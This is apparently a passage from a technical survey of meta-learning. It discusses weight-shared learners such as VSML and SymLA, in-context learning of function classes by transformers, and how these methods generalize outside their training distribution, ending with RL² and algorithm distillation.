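Before the first pull both records are empty, so this probability is one half whatever weights $g$ has. Swapping the records swaps the probabilities. Such a function is called permutation equivariant, meaning that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way, or $f(\rho(x)) = \rho(f(x))$ for every reordering $\rho$. Meta-training therefore cannot make this agent favour the left machine because of its position. The agent earns only 0.5 on average on its first pull, but it does equally well after the machines are swapped.

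The agent can still memorize anything that doesn't depend on position. On these tests, a single payout is nearly enough to tell which machine is better, so $g$ might learn to switch after every loss until a machine pays, then stay with it permanently. If the machines paid 20% and 30% of the time, an agent that did this would end up on the worse one nearly four times in ten.

### A learning algorithm made of identical parts

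Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, applied this kind of sharing to a whole learning algorithm. They named the design variable shared meta-learning, or VSML. In an ordinary network layer, a single number connects input $a$ to output $b$. VSML puts a small recurrent network there instead. All the copies have the same weights $\phi$, but each has its own state $s_{ab}$, which it updates using two messages:

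$$s_{ab} \leftarrow f_\phi(s_{ab},\, \overrightarrow{m}_a,\, \overleftarrow{m}_b).$$

The forward message $\overrightarrow{m}_a$ carries information from the input, such as the brightness of a pixel, and the backward message $\overleftarrow{m}_b$ carries information from the output, such as the error in the last prediction. To predict output $b$, VSML adds up the contributions of all the copies attached to it. A sum is the same in any order, so the rule can treat the top-left pixel differently from the others only on the basis of the data.

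MNIST has 784 pixels per image and ten classes, so there are 7,840 copies. Together they hold about 257,200 state variables, while the outer loop sets only about 2,400 weights. By contrast, an ordinary recurrent network with 500 units has 500 state variables and roughly 250,000 weights. Kirsch and Schmidhuber argue that such a network has ample room to store solutions to particular tasks but little memory for learning new ones.

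The first VSML experiment tested whether the system could hold a known learning algorithm, by training the small network to imitate backpropagation. One entry in each copy's state served as a weight and another as a bias, and the copy learned to change both as backpropagation would. The system then learned to classify MNIST digits with 90% accuracy just by running forward. It reached 80% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures not used in the imitation training. With a hidden layer, the figures fell to 87% and 76%. Real gradient descent did better, perhaps because small imitation errors build up. So this architecture can implement backpropagation, although that doesn't mean meta-training would find it.

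When Kirsch and Schmidhuber meta-trained VSML from scratch on MNIST, it learned a different method. The system processed 500 images one after another, and evolution strategies adjusted the shared weights to reduce its total prediction error. In testing, it learned faster than tuned gradient descent that also processed each image once. It also learned faster on Fashion-MNIST, though its final accuracy there was a little lower. If VSML misclassified an image and then received it again, it almost always classified it correctly with high confidence. Gradient descent had made little progress after twenty images. An ordinary recurrent network, meta-trained in the same way, overfitted badly to MNIST.

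VSML also worked on image sizes and numbers of classes that were absent from meta-training, which count as a new format under the four grades of shift. It also learned to judge whether the sum of some random numbers was positive. This task suits VSML unusually well, though it looks very different from classifying digits, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its inputs either. In these wider tests, Kirsch and Schmidhuber also scrambled the inputs during meta-training, so the architecture may not fully explain the results.

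### A symmetric reinforcement learner

SymLA (symmetric learning agent) adapts VSML to reinforcement learning. It has one copy of the small network for each pair of observation component and action. Every copy receives the last reward, and messages carry in the observation from one side and the last action from the other. Kirsch and colleagues compared SymLA with an ordinary recurrent agent.

The symmetry should make little difference on two-armed bandits where neither position has an advantage. According to the figures in Kirsch's thesis, both agents had an average regret (the reward lost by not always pulling the best arm) of about 1.5 over 100 pulls when tested on the kind of bandit they were meta-trained on.

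SymLA can also play bandits with any number of arms, because adding an arm only adds more copies. These are its regrets after meta-training on one number of arms and testing on another:

| Arms in meta-training | Tested on 2 | Tested on 8 | Tested on 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 120 | 140 |
| 8 | 12 | 13 | 17 |
| 12 | 20 | 15 | 17 |

The agent meta-trained on eight arms did as well on twelve as the agent meta-trained on twelve. The agent meta-trained on two arms did by far the best on two but failed on more. Its largest regrets can't be literally correct, because an agent can lose at most 100 units of reward in 100 pulls, but the contrast is too large for scale to explain. Since the agents had the same architecture, the failure must come from the training tasks. Sharing weights let the agent run on twelve arms but didn't ensure that it had learned a rule that works there.

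The next test used three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a jointed arm, and rocking a car out of a valley. Kirsch and colleagues meta-trained both agents on each problem with the observations and actions in their usual order, then shuffled the order. The ordinary agent failed on the shuffled versions, while SymLA did as well as before. This property is useful, but it follows from SymLA's design, which makes a shuffled problem equivalent to the original. The test therefore confirms the symmetry but shows little about how widely the learned rule applies.

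The same reasoning applies to a grid-world experiment in which collecting a heart earned 1 point and stepping on a trap lost 1. The ordinary agent collected hearts from the first episode, while SymLA began with rewards near zero and had to learn which object was good. When Kirsch and colleagues swapped the rewards, the ordinary agent kept collecting hearts and losing points, but SymLA learned to collect traps. Swapping the rewards is equivalent to swapping the parts of the observation that show hearts and traps, so the symmetry already guaranteed this result, although it looks like retargeting because only the reward changed. The symmetry would not have guaranteed success on a goal such as collecting both objects in a fixed order.

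In a harder test, Kirsch and colleagues moved SymLA from a grid world to pole balancing, which has different dynamics. SymLA improved on a random policy there, but the ordinary agent did not. The symmetry alone would not have been enough, because grid-world observations are zeros and ones, whereas the pole's position and angle vary continuously. The researchers had to mix the observations at random during meta-training to expose the agent to a wider range of values. In his thesis, Kirsch calls this generalization "still quite limited" and suggests larger networks and more varied tasks.

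SymLA also needs about 256 times as much computation as an ordinary recurrent agent if it has one copy of its small 16-unit network for each of that agent's weights.

### Teaching the symmetry with data

The 2022 study that distinguished task identification from general-purpose learning tried the opposite approach. Its system, GPICL, is a plain transformer without VSML's sharing. To create many tasks from one dataset, Kirsch and colleagues drew a random matrix $A$ and a random reordering $\rho$ of the ten labels for each task, and changed every example $(x, y)$ to

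$$(Ax,\; \rho(y)).$$

Each new input value is then a random mixture of all the old pixels, and a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7. $A$ and $\rho$ stay fixed within a task, so the transformer can work out from the examples which inputs go with which labels. No input or label keeps the same meaning across many tasks, so memorizing those meanings doesn't help.

The transformer learned task memorization when trained on few tasks and task identification when trained on more. With about 8,192 tasks or more, it also improved on new scramblings of MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST. Ten labels can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so 8,192 tasks cover at most 0.23% of the possible orders.

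The last transition was abrupt. Near 6,000 tasks, runs that differed only in their random seeds either memorized or learned generally, with almost none in between. With enough tasks, every run learned generally. A plausible reason is that each added task makes memorization harder for a network of fixed size, while a general procedure works equally well for any number of tasks. If so, the threshold should depend on the network and the kind of task.

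The size of the network's memory also mattered. An ordinary recurrent network can store what it learns from the examples only in its small state, whereas a transformer keeps intermediate results for every example in every layer. When Kirsch and colleagues compared several architectures, the size of this memory predicted learning ability much better than the number of weights did. This suggests that VSML's many state variables may help it for reasons unrelated to symmetry.

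When training GPICL on one set of tasks, the loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. Using one fixed label order for a large share of each batch removed the delay. The transformer first memorized that order and then, surprisingly, went on to learn generally.

Kirsch and colleagues compared the systems after meta-training on scrambled MNIST. Each learner saw 99 labeled examples from a dataset and then classified one more. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

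| Test dataset | GPICL | VSML | LSTM | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 73.7% | 79.0% | 25.4% | 70.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62.2% | 68.5% | 28.1% | 50.8% |
| Handwritten Japanese characters | 53.4% | 54.7% | 18.1% | 37.9% |
| CIFAR-10 colour photographs | 19.4% | 24.1% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 14.6% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 10.2% |

Each GPICL and VSML figure is based on 768 predictions, so a gap of one or two points could be chance, but VSML was ahead on all five datasets. The plain transformer still came close, and it also learned on datasets unlike its training data. The margin over gradient descent is less impressive than it looks because the baseline made only one update per example, whereas a programmer with only 99 examples would normally train on them many times.

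### Both approaches assume that order is meaningless

VSML and GPICL both ignore how pixels are arranged, VSML because of its structure and GPICL because the random mixing destroys the arrangement. Unlike convolutional networks, they can't use the fact that neighbouring pixels in real photographs usually belong to the same object, which probably explains part of their poor results on CIFAR-10. GPICL did much better when Kirsch and colleagues passed the images through a network already trained on ImageNet, which supplied knowledge about photographs, and scrambled that network's outputs instead of the pixels. It then reached about 45% on CIFAR-10 after 100 examples, even though its own meta-training had still used only MNIST.

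Like the fixed step length in Celo2, a built-in symmetry holds however far a test task is from the training tasks. But it cannot hold only partially. If the left slot machine were better in 90% of real tasks, a good learner would try it first and switch if it didn't pay. An equivariant agent cannot favor the left machine at the start unless its designer adds an input that marks it. A transformer could learn this preference from training data in which the left machine is better in 90% of tasks.

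The cost of learning a symmetry from data is easier to measure in TabPFN, a transformer that classifies rows of a table in context after meta-training on synthetic tables. Arbel, Salinas and Hutter (2025), in *EquiTabPFN*, compared any such learner $f$ with a symmetrized version, $f^{\text{equi}}$. The symmetrized version runs $f$ once for every order of the class labels, undoes each reordering, and averages the predictions. They proved that the expected losses satisfy

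$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathcal{L}(f^{\text{equi}}) + \mathcal{E}(f), \qquad \mathcal{E}(f) \ge 0,$$

where $\mathcal{E}(f)$, the equivariance gap, is zero only if $f$ is already equivariant. For instance, suppose $f$ gives "red" a probability of 0.7 when red is class one and 0.5 when red is class two. The symmetrized prediction is 0.6 in both cases, and with squared error the inconsistency adds 0.01 to the average loss on that output. The proof assumes that every label order is equally likely and that the loss treats all labels alike. Without these assumptions the gap can be negative, which means that imposing the symmetry would make predictions worse.

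The gap caused by TabPFN's dependence on label order shrank slowly during meta-training but never came close to zero, even with millions of synthetic datasets. Averaging over every label order would remove it, but that would take 3,628,800 runs for ten classes. Arbel and colleagues instead built an equivariant version. On 30 real datasets, its average AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, was 0.893, compared with 0.891 for TabPFN, and the two models were statistically tied.

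The symmetry helped more clearly with new formats. The equivariant model accepts any number of classes, while TabPFN's inputs and outputs have a fixed size. The equivariant model was meta-trained on at most ten classes, but on nine datasets with more than ten it scored 0.951, compared with 0.942 for random forests, a standard method for tables. Varied data therefore gave TabPFN nearly all the accuracy that the symmetry could provide on familiar formats, but could not extend it to larger ones. GPICL has a similar limitation, because a random projection must first convert inputs of a different size to the size it was built for.

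*Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves bounds on how much experience a reinforcement learner needs, and finds that using a symmetry reduces this amount more when the environment is more repetitive. If the left half of a maze mirrors the right half, an agent that uses this symmetry has about half as many distinct situations to learn about, but it gains nothing in a maze without such repetition.

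Sharing can also discard useful information. For example, a learned optimizer that runs separately on each weight ignores the relations between weights. *GradMetaNet* (Gelberg, Eitan and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker restriction. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's function unchanged, so *GradMetaNet* requires only that the optimizer's updates be reordered in the same way. It can therefore combine information from many neurons and from the separate gradients of many training examples. Optimizers with this component needed up to 4.63 times fewer steps than Adam. Some of the gain may come from the extra gradient information rather than the symmetry, and faster training on these tasks is not by itself evidence of wider transfer.

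Other researchers have looked for more natural variety than random scrambling provides. Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, meta-trained a transformer on small image datasets from ten domains, including plants, vehicles and microscopy. They left out one domain at a time and tested the transformer on it. It could match, and sometimes beat, models trained on one large dataset. But every image first passed through a network trained on ImageNet, which contains many animals and vehicles, so part of the system had already been trained on images like those in some of the left-out domains. The transformer also had a symmetry, since reordering the examples in its context did not change its predictions.

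## What do transformers trained on function classes do with other functions?

GPICL, the plain transformer trained on scrambled images, learned to classify pictures unlike those in its training. But there is no known best way to learn a new kind of picture from 99 examples, so it is hard to tell what procedure the transformer follows. Researchers therefore also train transformers on simple mathematical functions, for which they can calculate the best answer. They can then check whether the transformer's predictions match those of a textbook method, and whether they still match when the functions change. The predictions match closely on functions like those in training. On other functions the transformer often fails, and many of these failures are what one would expect from a learner that considers only the functions it was trained on.

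### Learning a function from a prompt

Much of this work follows a design from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* by Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022). They picked a random function $f$ from some class, picked random inputs, and gave the transformer the sequence

$$x_1,\ f(x_1),\ x_2,\ f(x_2),\ \dots,\ x_k,\ f(x_k),\ x_{k+1}.$$

The transformer had to predict $f(x_{k+1})$. Each prompt used a new function, so the transformer could predict well only by working out the function from the examples.

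In the main experiment, every input was a list of 20 random numbers, and the function multiplied each number by a coefficient and added up the results, $f(x) = w^\top x$. The textbook method for such linear functions is least squares, which chooses the coefficients $w$ that minimize

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - w^\top x_i\right)^2.$$

Without noise, 20 examples determine 20 coefficients, so least squares makes no errors after the 20th example. On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

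The transformer was not looking up stored functions. It saw 32 million sets of coefficients in training, but Garg and colleagues calculated that using the closest of them would give an error of about 0.2, which is higher than the transformer's own error. A version trained on only 10,000 functions did about as well as the original, although using its closest training function would have given an error of about 0.5. However, these test functions were only new draws from the training distribution.

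Other transformers learned harder classes of functions. Given 100 examples from a random decision tree, which reaches its answer through four yes-or-no questions about the input, one transformer had an error of 0.12. XGBoost, a standard method for fitting trees, had an error of 0.62. Its error was 0.31 when it received only the signs of the inputs, which were all the trees used. The transformer probably did better because it had learned what these trees are like, whereas XGBoost is built for a much wider range of data.

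### Do these transformers run a known algorithm?

If a transformer predicts as well as least squares, it might be carrying out least squares internally, or something close to it. A simple calculation shows how it could begin. Suppose gradient descent starts with all coefficients at zero and takes one step on the examples. Its prediction for a new input $x$ is then

$$\alpha \sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x),$$

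where $\alpha$ is the step size. Attention, the operation that lets a transformer use earlier positions, can compute a sum like this in a simplified form. It measures how similar the new input is to each earlier one, then adds up the earlier answers using those similarities as weights.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out one step of gradient descent, and that more layers can carry out more steps. They proved a similar result for ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ to the least-squares sum to keep the coefficients small. For example, if the only data point is $y = 2$ at $x = 1$, least squares gives a coefficient of 2, and ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ gives 1.

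These proofs show only that suitable network weights exist. To find out what training produces, Akyürek and colleagues compared trained transformers with several textbook methods on linear functions of eight inputs. The predictions of a 16-layer transformer closely matched those of least squares. With fewer than eight examples, many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and the transformer still closely matched the standard version of least squares, which uses the smallest coefficients.

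Networks with one layer behaved most like a single step of gradient descent, though the match was poor. Those with two to four layers behaved most like ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares.

Akyürek and colleagues also looked for intermediate results inside a trained transformer by training small separate networks, called probes, to read quantities from its activations. The probes could recover the sum of each input times its answer at around layer 7 and the least-squares coefficients at around layer 12, the same order as in a textbook calculation. They did much worse on a transformer that had learned only one fixed function. These results suggest that the transformer may do a similar calculation, but a probe can find information that the network doesn't use.

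In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues found more direct evidence in simplified transformers with attention but without the usual layers between attention steps. Training gave these networks weights similar to those people had worked out by hand for gradient descent, as Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) report in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) cautions that findings from simplified models may not carry over to standard transformers.

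Trained transformers' lack of precision suggests that the methods they learn may not carry over to other functions. Liu, Grogan and colleagues found in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* that the error of trained transformers stopped falling at about $10^{-5}$, while gradient descent reached an error a billion times smaller. The architecture does allow exact answers, at least in easy cases. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives a hand-built transformer that computes the exact least-squares solution to a simple regression problem, but training apparently finds an approximation.

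A bigger gap in the evidence is that several methods give the same answers on the training distribution. Akyürek and colleagues drew the coefficients from a normal distribution centred on zero. For such functions, least squares is also the best method for someone who knows the training distribution. When noise is added to the answers, the best method becomes ridge regression, with $\lambda$ equal to the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the coefficients. The transformers trained on noisy data switched to ridge regression too. Their predictions are therefore at least as consistent with learning the training distribution as with learning a general algorithm. These two explanations differ only in what they predict for functions left out of training.

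### What an ideal predictor does with an unfamiliar function

Suppose every training prompt comes from either $y = x$ or $y = -x$, with a little noise in the answers. The best predictor for such prompts averages the two functions' predictions, weighting each by that function's probability under Bayes' rule.

Now give this predictor examples from $y = 3x$. Neither function fits, but $y = x$ comes closer. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the odds in favour of $y = x$ are

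$$\exp\!\left(\frac{6\sum_i x_i^2}{\sigma^2}\right) \text{ to } 1.$$

A single example at $x = 1$, with noise of variance 1, gives odds of about 400 to 1 in favor of $y = x$. The predictor therefore outputs 2 at $x = 2$, whereas least squares finds the slope of 3 and outputs 6. More examples increase the odds in favor of the wrong function.

This predictor is the best possible one for its training distribution, so better training on the same distribution would not fix the problem. The bell-curve experiments could not reveal this failure because a bell curve gives every set of coefficients some probability. With enough examples, an ideal predictor trained on it finds the right coefficients, however unusual they are. Researchers can tell the two accounts apart only by leaving some functions out of training completely.

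### Leaving out part of a sphere

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, ran this test with linear functions of ten inputs. Each function's ten coefficients formed a vector of length 1, so the possible functions made up the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. The training functions came only from a cap of this sphere, the region within a certain angle of a chosen pole. On a globe, a cap with a half-angle of 90 degrees around the North Pole is the northern hemisphere, and one of 120 degrees reaches down to 30 degrees south.

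Twelve transformers were trained on spherical caps with half-angles from 15 to 180 degrees, and each was tested on narrow bands all the way to the opposite pole. Transformers with half-angles below about 120 degrees did well inside their caps and worse outside. Above about 120 degrees, they did about equally well everywhere, including on the part of the sphere left out of training. When the answers contained noise, this change happened at about 135 degrees.

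An ideal Bayesian predictor would never make this switch. However wide the cap, it would give no probability to functions outside it, and could at best choose the nearest function inside. Goddard and colleagues conclude that the transformers generalized because they failed to learn the ideal solution for their training tasks. Even some specialists did better near the opposite pole than the ideal predictor could. Their caps had half-angles of 45 degrees or more, and in ten dimensions a 45-degree cap covers less than 1% of the sphere.

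By the same calculation, a 120-degree cap covers about 94% of the sphere, which makes the general solution look less impressive. But coverage can't fully explain the switch, which came at about the same angle in three dimensions, where a 120-degree cap covers only 75% of the sphere. The angle also stayed about the same when the transformer had two or three layers instead of ten. One possible reason for the switch is that excluding the last part of the sphere improves training predictions very little, so the network learns a rule that ignores the boundary. Nobody has yet derived the angle from theory.

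The number of training functions mattered as well. Raventós and colleagues had shown in 2023 that this number affects whether a transformer can learn new functions from the same distribution. Goddard and colleagues varied both the number of functions, from 4 to 2,048, and the width of the cap, training 480 transformers in all. They found three kinds of outcome:

| Training functions | New functions inside the cap | Functions near the opposite pole |
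|---|---|---|
| Too few | Poor | Poor |
| Enough, from a narrow cap | Good | Poor |
| Enough, from a wide cap | Good | Good |

In the first case, the network had in effect memorized its training functions, as GPICL did when trained on few tasks. In the second, it could learn new functions, but only of the same kind as those in training. Adding more functions from a narrow cap did not produce the third outcome, so the number of training tasks is a poor measure of their variety.

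Specialists beat least squares on short prompts inside their caps, though the one trained on the 15-degree cap did worse on long prompts. Least squares cannot determine ten coefficients from fewer than ten examples, but a specialist's training has already narrowed down where on the sphere the coefficients are likely to be. Before any examples, a predictor that guesses the centre of a 15-degree cap has an expected squared error of at most 0.07, while least squares starts with all coefficients at zero and has an error of 1. The general transformers performed much like least squares, except that their errors never reached exactly zero. A designer who wants generality therefore has to give up the specialists' advantage on short prompts.

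Goddard and colleagues found similar switches with other kinds of function. When the task was to predict only whether $w^\top x$ was positive, the switch came at about 135 degrees. For small neural networks, it came at about 60 or 135 degrees, depending on how they sampled the networks' weights. They always tested a transformer on the same kind of function it had trained on. In the main experiments, all the functions were linear, so these results concern a region of that family left out of training.

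Theory supports some transfer of this kind. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) constructs a linear function that has zero probability density in training and proves that the error on it can be negligible if the training functions are sufficiently diverse. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) proves a more general bound, which limits the error when the test distribution is close to the training distribution and weakens as the two move apart.

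### Coefficients that are too large

Training on a cap tests whether a transformer can handle new directions but not new lengths, since every arrow has length 1. Transformers trained on caps of at least 45 degrees also handled shorter arrows. Larger coefficients are harder, and Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026) argue in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* that they expose a basic limit of transformers.

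In-distribution in-context learning means predicting accurately for functions and inputs drawn from the training distributions. Distribution-independent in-context learning means predicting accurately for every function in the class and every input, given any examples that determine the function. Least squares does this for linear functions.

One experiment used transformers trained on polynomials of degree 1 to 6, with a separate network for each degree. In training, the inputs and coefficients were random numbers between $-1$ and $1$. The test coefficients came from a wider range, between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$. For every degree, the error was close to zero at first and then rose by several orders of magnitude as $\sigma$ increased, while least squares stayed exact.

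Naim and colleagues call this rise a cliff and consider it inconsistent with a standard regression algorithm. But it is close to what the Bayesian account predicts. Imagine a predictor that works out the true slope and intercept of a straight line, then moves any coefficient outside the training range to the nearest end of that range. An ideal predictor that had learned the training distribution would do roughly this. Its average squared error works out at

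$$\frac{4(\sigma-1)^3}{9\sigma}.$$

The table compares this formula with the errors that Naim and colleagues measured for straight lines.

| Range of test coefficients | Transformer | Predictor limited to the training range |
|---|---|---|
| $-1$ to 1 | 0.000009 | 0 |
| $-2$ to 2 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| $-3$ to 3 | 0.62 | 1.19 |
| $-5$ to 5 | 4.29 | 5.69 |
| $-10$ to 10 | 27.06 | 32.40 |

The transformer did somewhat better than the limited predictor on every wider range, but its errors grew in much the same way. Similar average errors do not prove that the two make the same predictions, but the sharp rise in error could come largely from the training distribution, which gave no probability to coefficients above 1.

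An earlier result fits this explanation. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on functions whose coefficients were drawn from a bell curve, which has no upper limit. When they tripled the coefficients at test time, the error after 40 examples rose only from 0.0006 to about 0.03.

Naim and colleagues emphasize the architecture instead. They prove that a standard transformer's output has a fixed maximum, whatever the prompt contains, because final normalization, the last step before the output, rescales the activations to a limited size. Such a network cannot be accurate for every straight line, since most lines rise without limit.

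This proof is sound, but the limit doesn't explain most of the measured error. A transformer trained without final normalization had no such limit, yet its errors were about the same (0.63 when coefficients reached 3, and 35.98 when they reached 10). Naim and colleagues also multiplied all the answers in a prompt by the same factor. Least squares multiplies its prediction by that factor too, but neither transformer had learned to do this, and their predictions grew more slowly.

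One of their findings fits poorly with the Bayesian account. They divided the answers in each prompt by their typical size, then scaled the prediction back up. This should turn a line with large coefficients into something close to a training example, but the failure remained. Longer training and a wider training range changed the size of the errors but did not remove the pattern.

### Inputs that never occurred in training

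The Bayesian account explains failures on unfamiliar functions, but not on unfamiliar inputs. An ideal predictor infers which coefficients best explain the examples, and this inference does not depend on how common the inputs were in training. If a trained transformer fails when only the inputs change, it no longer approximates the ideal predictor well on those inputs.

Small changes to the inputs raised the error only slightly in the 2022 experiments. Garg and colleagues tried prompts in which each of the 20 input numbers kept the same sign across all the examples, while the new input had random signs. After 40 examples the error was 0.004, compared with 0.0006 for ordinary prompts. Changing the size of the inputs raised the error more, to 0.30 when they divided the inputs by three and 0.58 when they multiplied them by three.

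Hill and colleagues made a more drastic change by training only on inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace of a 20-dimensional space. In two dimensions, this is like training on points along a horizontal line and testing on points along a vertical one. The transformer did well on new functions with familiar inputs, but badly on inputs from the other ten dimensions, where least squares works as well as before. The error rose gradually as they blended familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones. It did not match the error of least squares applied only to the familiar part, so the transformer was not simply ignoring the rest.

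This failure is less surprising given how the network learns. If the missing dimensions are ten input numbers that are always zero in training, the weights that multiply those numbers have no effect on any training prediction, so training cannot give them useful values. A cap of the sphere leaves out many arrows, but those it includes still vary in every dimension. In a smaller experiment, Goddard and colleagues restricted the inputs to a cap instead of the coefficients and again found a switch to general performance, at about 105 degrees, though it was less clear. A transformer can apparently extend what it has learned to new combinations of familiar dimensions more easily than to dimensions it has never used.

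Hill and colleagues found very similar results when they restricted the coefficients, but not the inputs, to ten dimensions. Here the Bayesian account does predict failure, because the training functions never depended on the other ten dimensions. The similar results in the two experiments may therefore have different causes.

They conclude that transformers do not learn least squares. That is right if least squares means a method that works on any inputs. But a transformer may still carry out an approximate version over the range of inputs it was trained on, and the probing results of Akyürek and colleagues are consistent with this.

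The failures also show up in the network's activations. With familiar inputs, the activations just before the output varied mainly along two directions that were nearly the same for every prompt, but with unfamiliar inputs the directions changed from prompt to prompt. Errors tended to be larger on prompts with less stable directions. This could help people detect when inputs fall outside the range where a transformer's method works.

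Naim and colleagues found another such trace in the attention weights, which determine how much each example contributes to a prediction. They summarized these weights $a_j$, which add up to 1, as an effective number of positions,

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

The effective number of positions is 40 if attention is spread evenly over 40 positions, and 1 if it all goes to one. In the transformer trained on straight lines, this number fell to about 1.8 in the first layer when the new input was drawn from a range nine times as wide as in training. A straight line has two unknown coefficients, so using so few positions leaves the network little information for estimating them. But forcing the attention to spread out did not restore accuracy, either in a trained network or in new ones trained that way. The narrowing of attention may therefore be a symptom of the problem rather than its main cause.

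### New combinations of familiar functions

Learning functions from a new family should be even harder. Garg and colleagues reported one apparent success. A transformer trained on functions computed by small neural networks could also learn linear functions. Its error after 100 examples was 0.01. It learned more slowly than least squares, at about the speed of a neural network trained on the same examples.

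A linear function is, however, a special case of those neural networks. They were built from ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and for any number $z$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z.$$

Two ReLU units can reproduce any linear function exactly. Networks with random weights almost never produce such functions, but a learner that considers the whole class could still find them. Testing on linear functions is therefore closer to testing on a left-out region of the training class than on a new family of functions.

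A clearer test is to train a transformer on several kinds of function separately and then test it on combinations of them. Yadlowsky and colleagues (2023) did this and found that transformers could select the right kind of function from the examples but had trouble with weighted averages of two kinds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* whether training on one combination would help with others.

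One transformer was trained on four basic waves of unknown height $\phi$, such as $\phi \sin x$ and $\phi \cos 2x$. A second was trained on the same four waves plus weighted combinations of $\sin x$ and $\sin 2x$. The first was also trained on $\phi \sin 3x$ so that both had the same number of function types. The table gives their average squared errors after 30 to 40 examples.

| Test function | Trained on single waves | Also trained on one combination |
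|---|---|---|
| Single waves (average) | 0.00002 | 0.00004 |
| $\sin x$ with $\cos x$ | 0.0017 | 0.0027 |
| $\sin x$ with $\cos 2x$ | 0.061 | 0.0002 |
| $\cos x$ with $\sin 2x$ | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| All four waves | 0.184 | 0.0007 |

The second transformer's average error was about 30 times lower than the first's across the six combinations that were in neither one's training data. The first did slightly better on single waves and on combinations of $\sin x$ and $\cos x$.

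The first transformer was trained on all four waves. Least squares could solve all these tasks by treating the heights of the four waves as four unknown coefficients. But only one wave was present at a time in training, so the transformer could do well by identifying that wave and estimating its height. Zhang and colleagues note that, given a weighted combination, a transformer typically predicts just one of the component waves. The Bayesian account predicts this behavior, which resembles how the predictor trained on $y = x$ and $y = -x$ outputs the closer of the two.

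Training on one kind of combination was enough to change this behaviour. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as generalization within a type of problem but not between types. The extra training tasks turned what had been a new family into a held-out part of a familiar one, so the transformer still needed to be given an example of combining functions.

Training on more kinds of combination reduced the error further. When the task was to learn products of waves instead of weighted combinations, the error on $\sin x \times \cos 2x$, which none of the transformers had been trained on, was 0.023 after training on single waves only. It fell to 0.0076 with one product in training, 0.0066 with two and 0.0022 with four. The total amount of training stayed the same, so the improvement came from variety. Large-scale pretraining did not remove the need for variety. A version of the language model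 LLaMA-3 that Zhang and colleagues adapted to function fitting also failed on new types of combination until its training included a few.

Transformers that have learned the components of a task and some of their combinations can still fail on new combinations. In a related experiment, *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added pairs of repeating number sequences, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Certain pairs of repeat lengths were left out of training, although each length appeared in other pairs. Transformers learned the training pairs but failed on the missing ones. Larger models and denser training data improved performance on the missing pairs, but helped only slightly when the repeat lengths were outside the training range.

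## What does algorithm distillation learn?

Unlike the transformers that learned functions from examples they were given, a reinforcement learner has to gather its own examples, so it must learn to explore as well as to use what it finds. Researchers can train a network to do both by rewarding it for its total score over several attempts at an unknown task. In algorithm distillation, the network instead learns to imitate an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from records of that algorithm's learning. The network might learn from these records how to improve at a task, or only how to recognize which familiar task it is facing. Most of the experiments so far are consistent with both explanations, because the test tasks closely resemble the training tasks.

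### Training on reward over several attempts

Two groups described the reward-based method in November 2016. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network that receives the current observation, its last action and the resulting reward. The network keeps its memory between episodes of the same task and starts each new task with a blank memory. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm slowly changes the weights to raise the total reward over all the episodes on a task. This produces a second, faster learning procedure that runs in the network's memory, hence the name RL². *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the objective makes exploration worthwhile because what the agent finds early on raises its reward in later episodes, so the network doesn't need to be told to explore.

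RL² did about as well as hand-designed methods on small problems. With ten slot machines and 100 pulls, it earned 83.5 on average, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index, a classic method that is close to optimal for such problems, and 49.9 for random play. But with 50 machines and 500 pulls, RL² earned 438.9 and the Gittins index earned 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins index's choices, and it did as well as the index. The network could therefore represent a better strategy than the one found by trial and error in the outer loop.

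They also trained RL² to find a target in small mazes, with two episodes per maze. In new mazes of the same size, the average length of its successful routes fell from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second. It also improved in larger mazes from the same family, which were left out of training, from 180.1 steps to 151.8. But it used its experience less reliably there. The second route was at least as short as the first in 71% of the larger mazes, compared with 92% of the small ones.

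*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) showed how closely the learned procedure can fit its training tasks. In one bandit task, nine arms gave a reward of 1 and one arm gave 5. An eleventh arm gave at most 1, but the amount revealed which arm gave 5. The network had five pulls and learned to pull the eleventh arm once and then the best arm four times, which earns 20.55 on average. Trying the other arms in turn until one gave 5 would earn only 11 on average.

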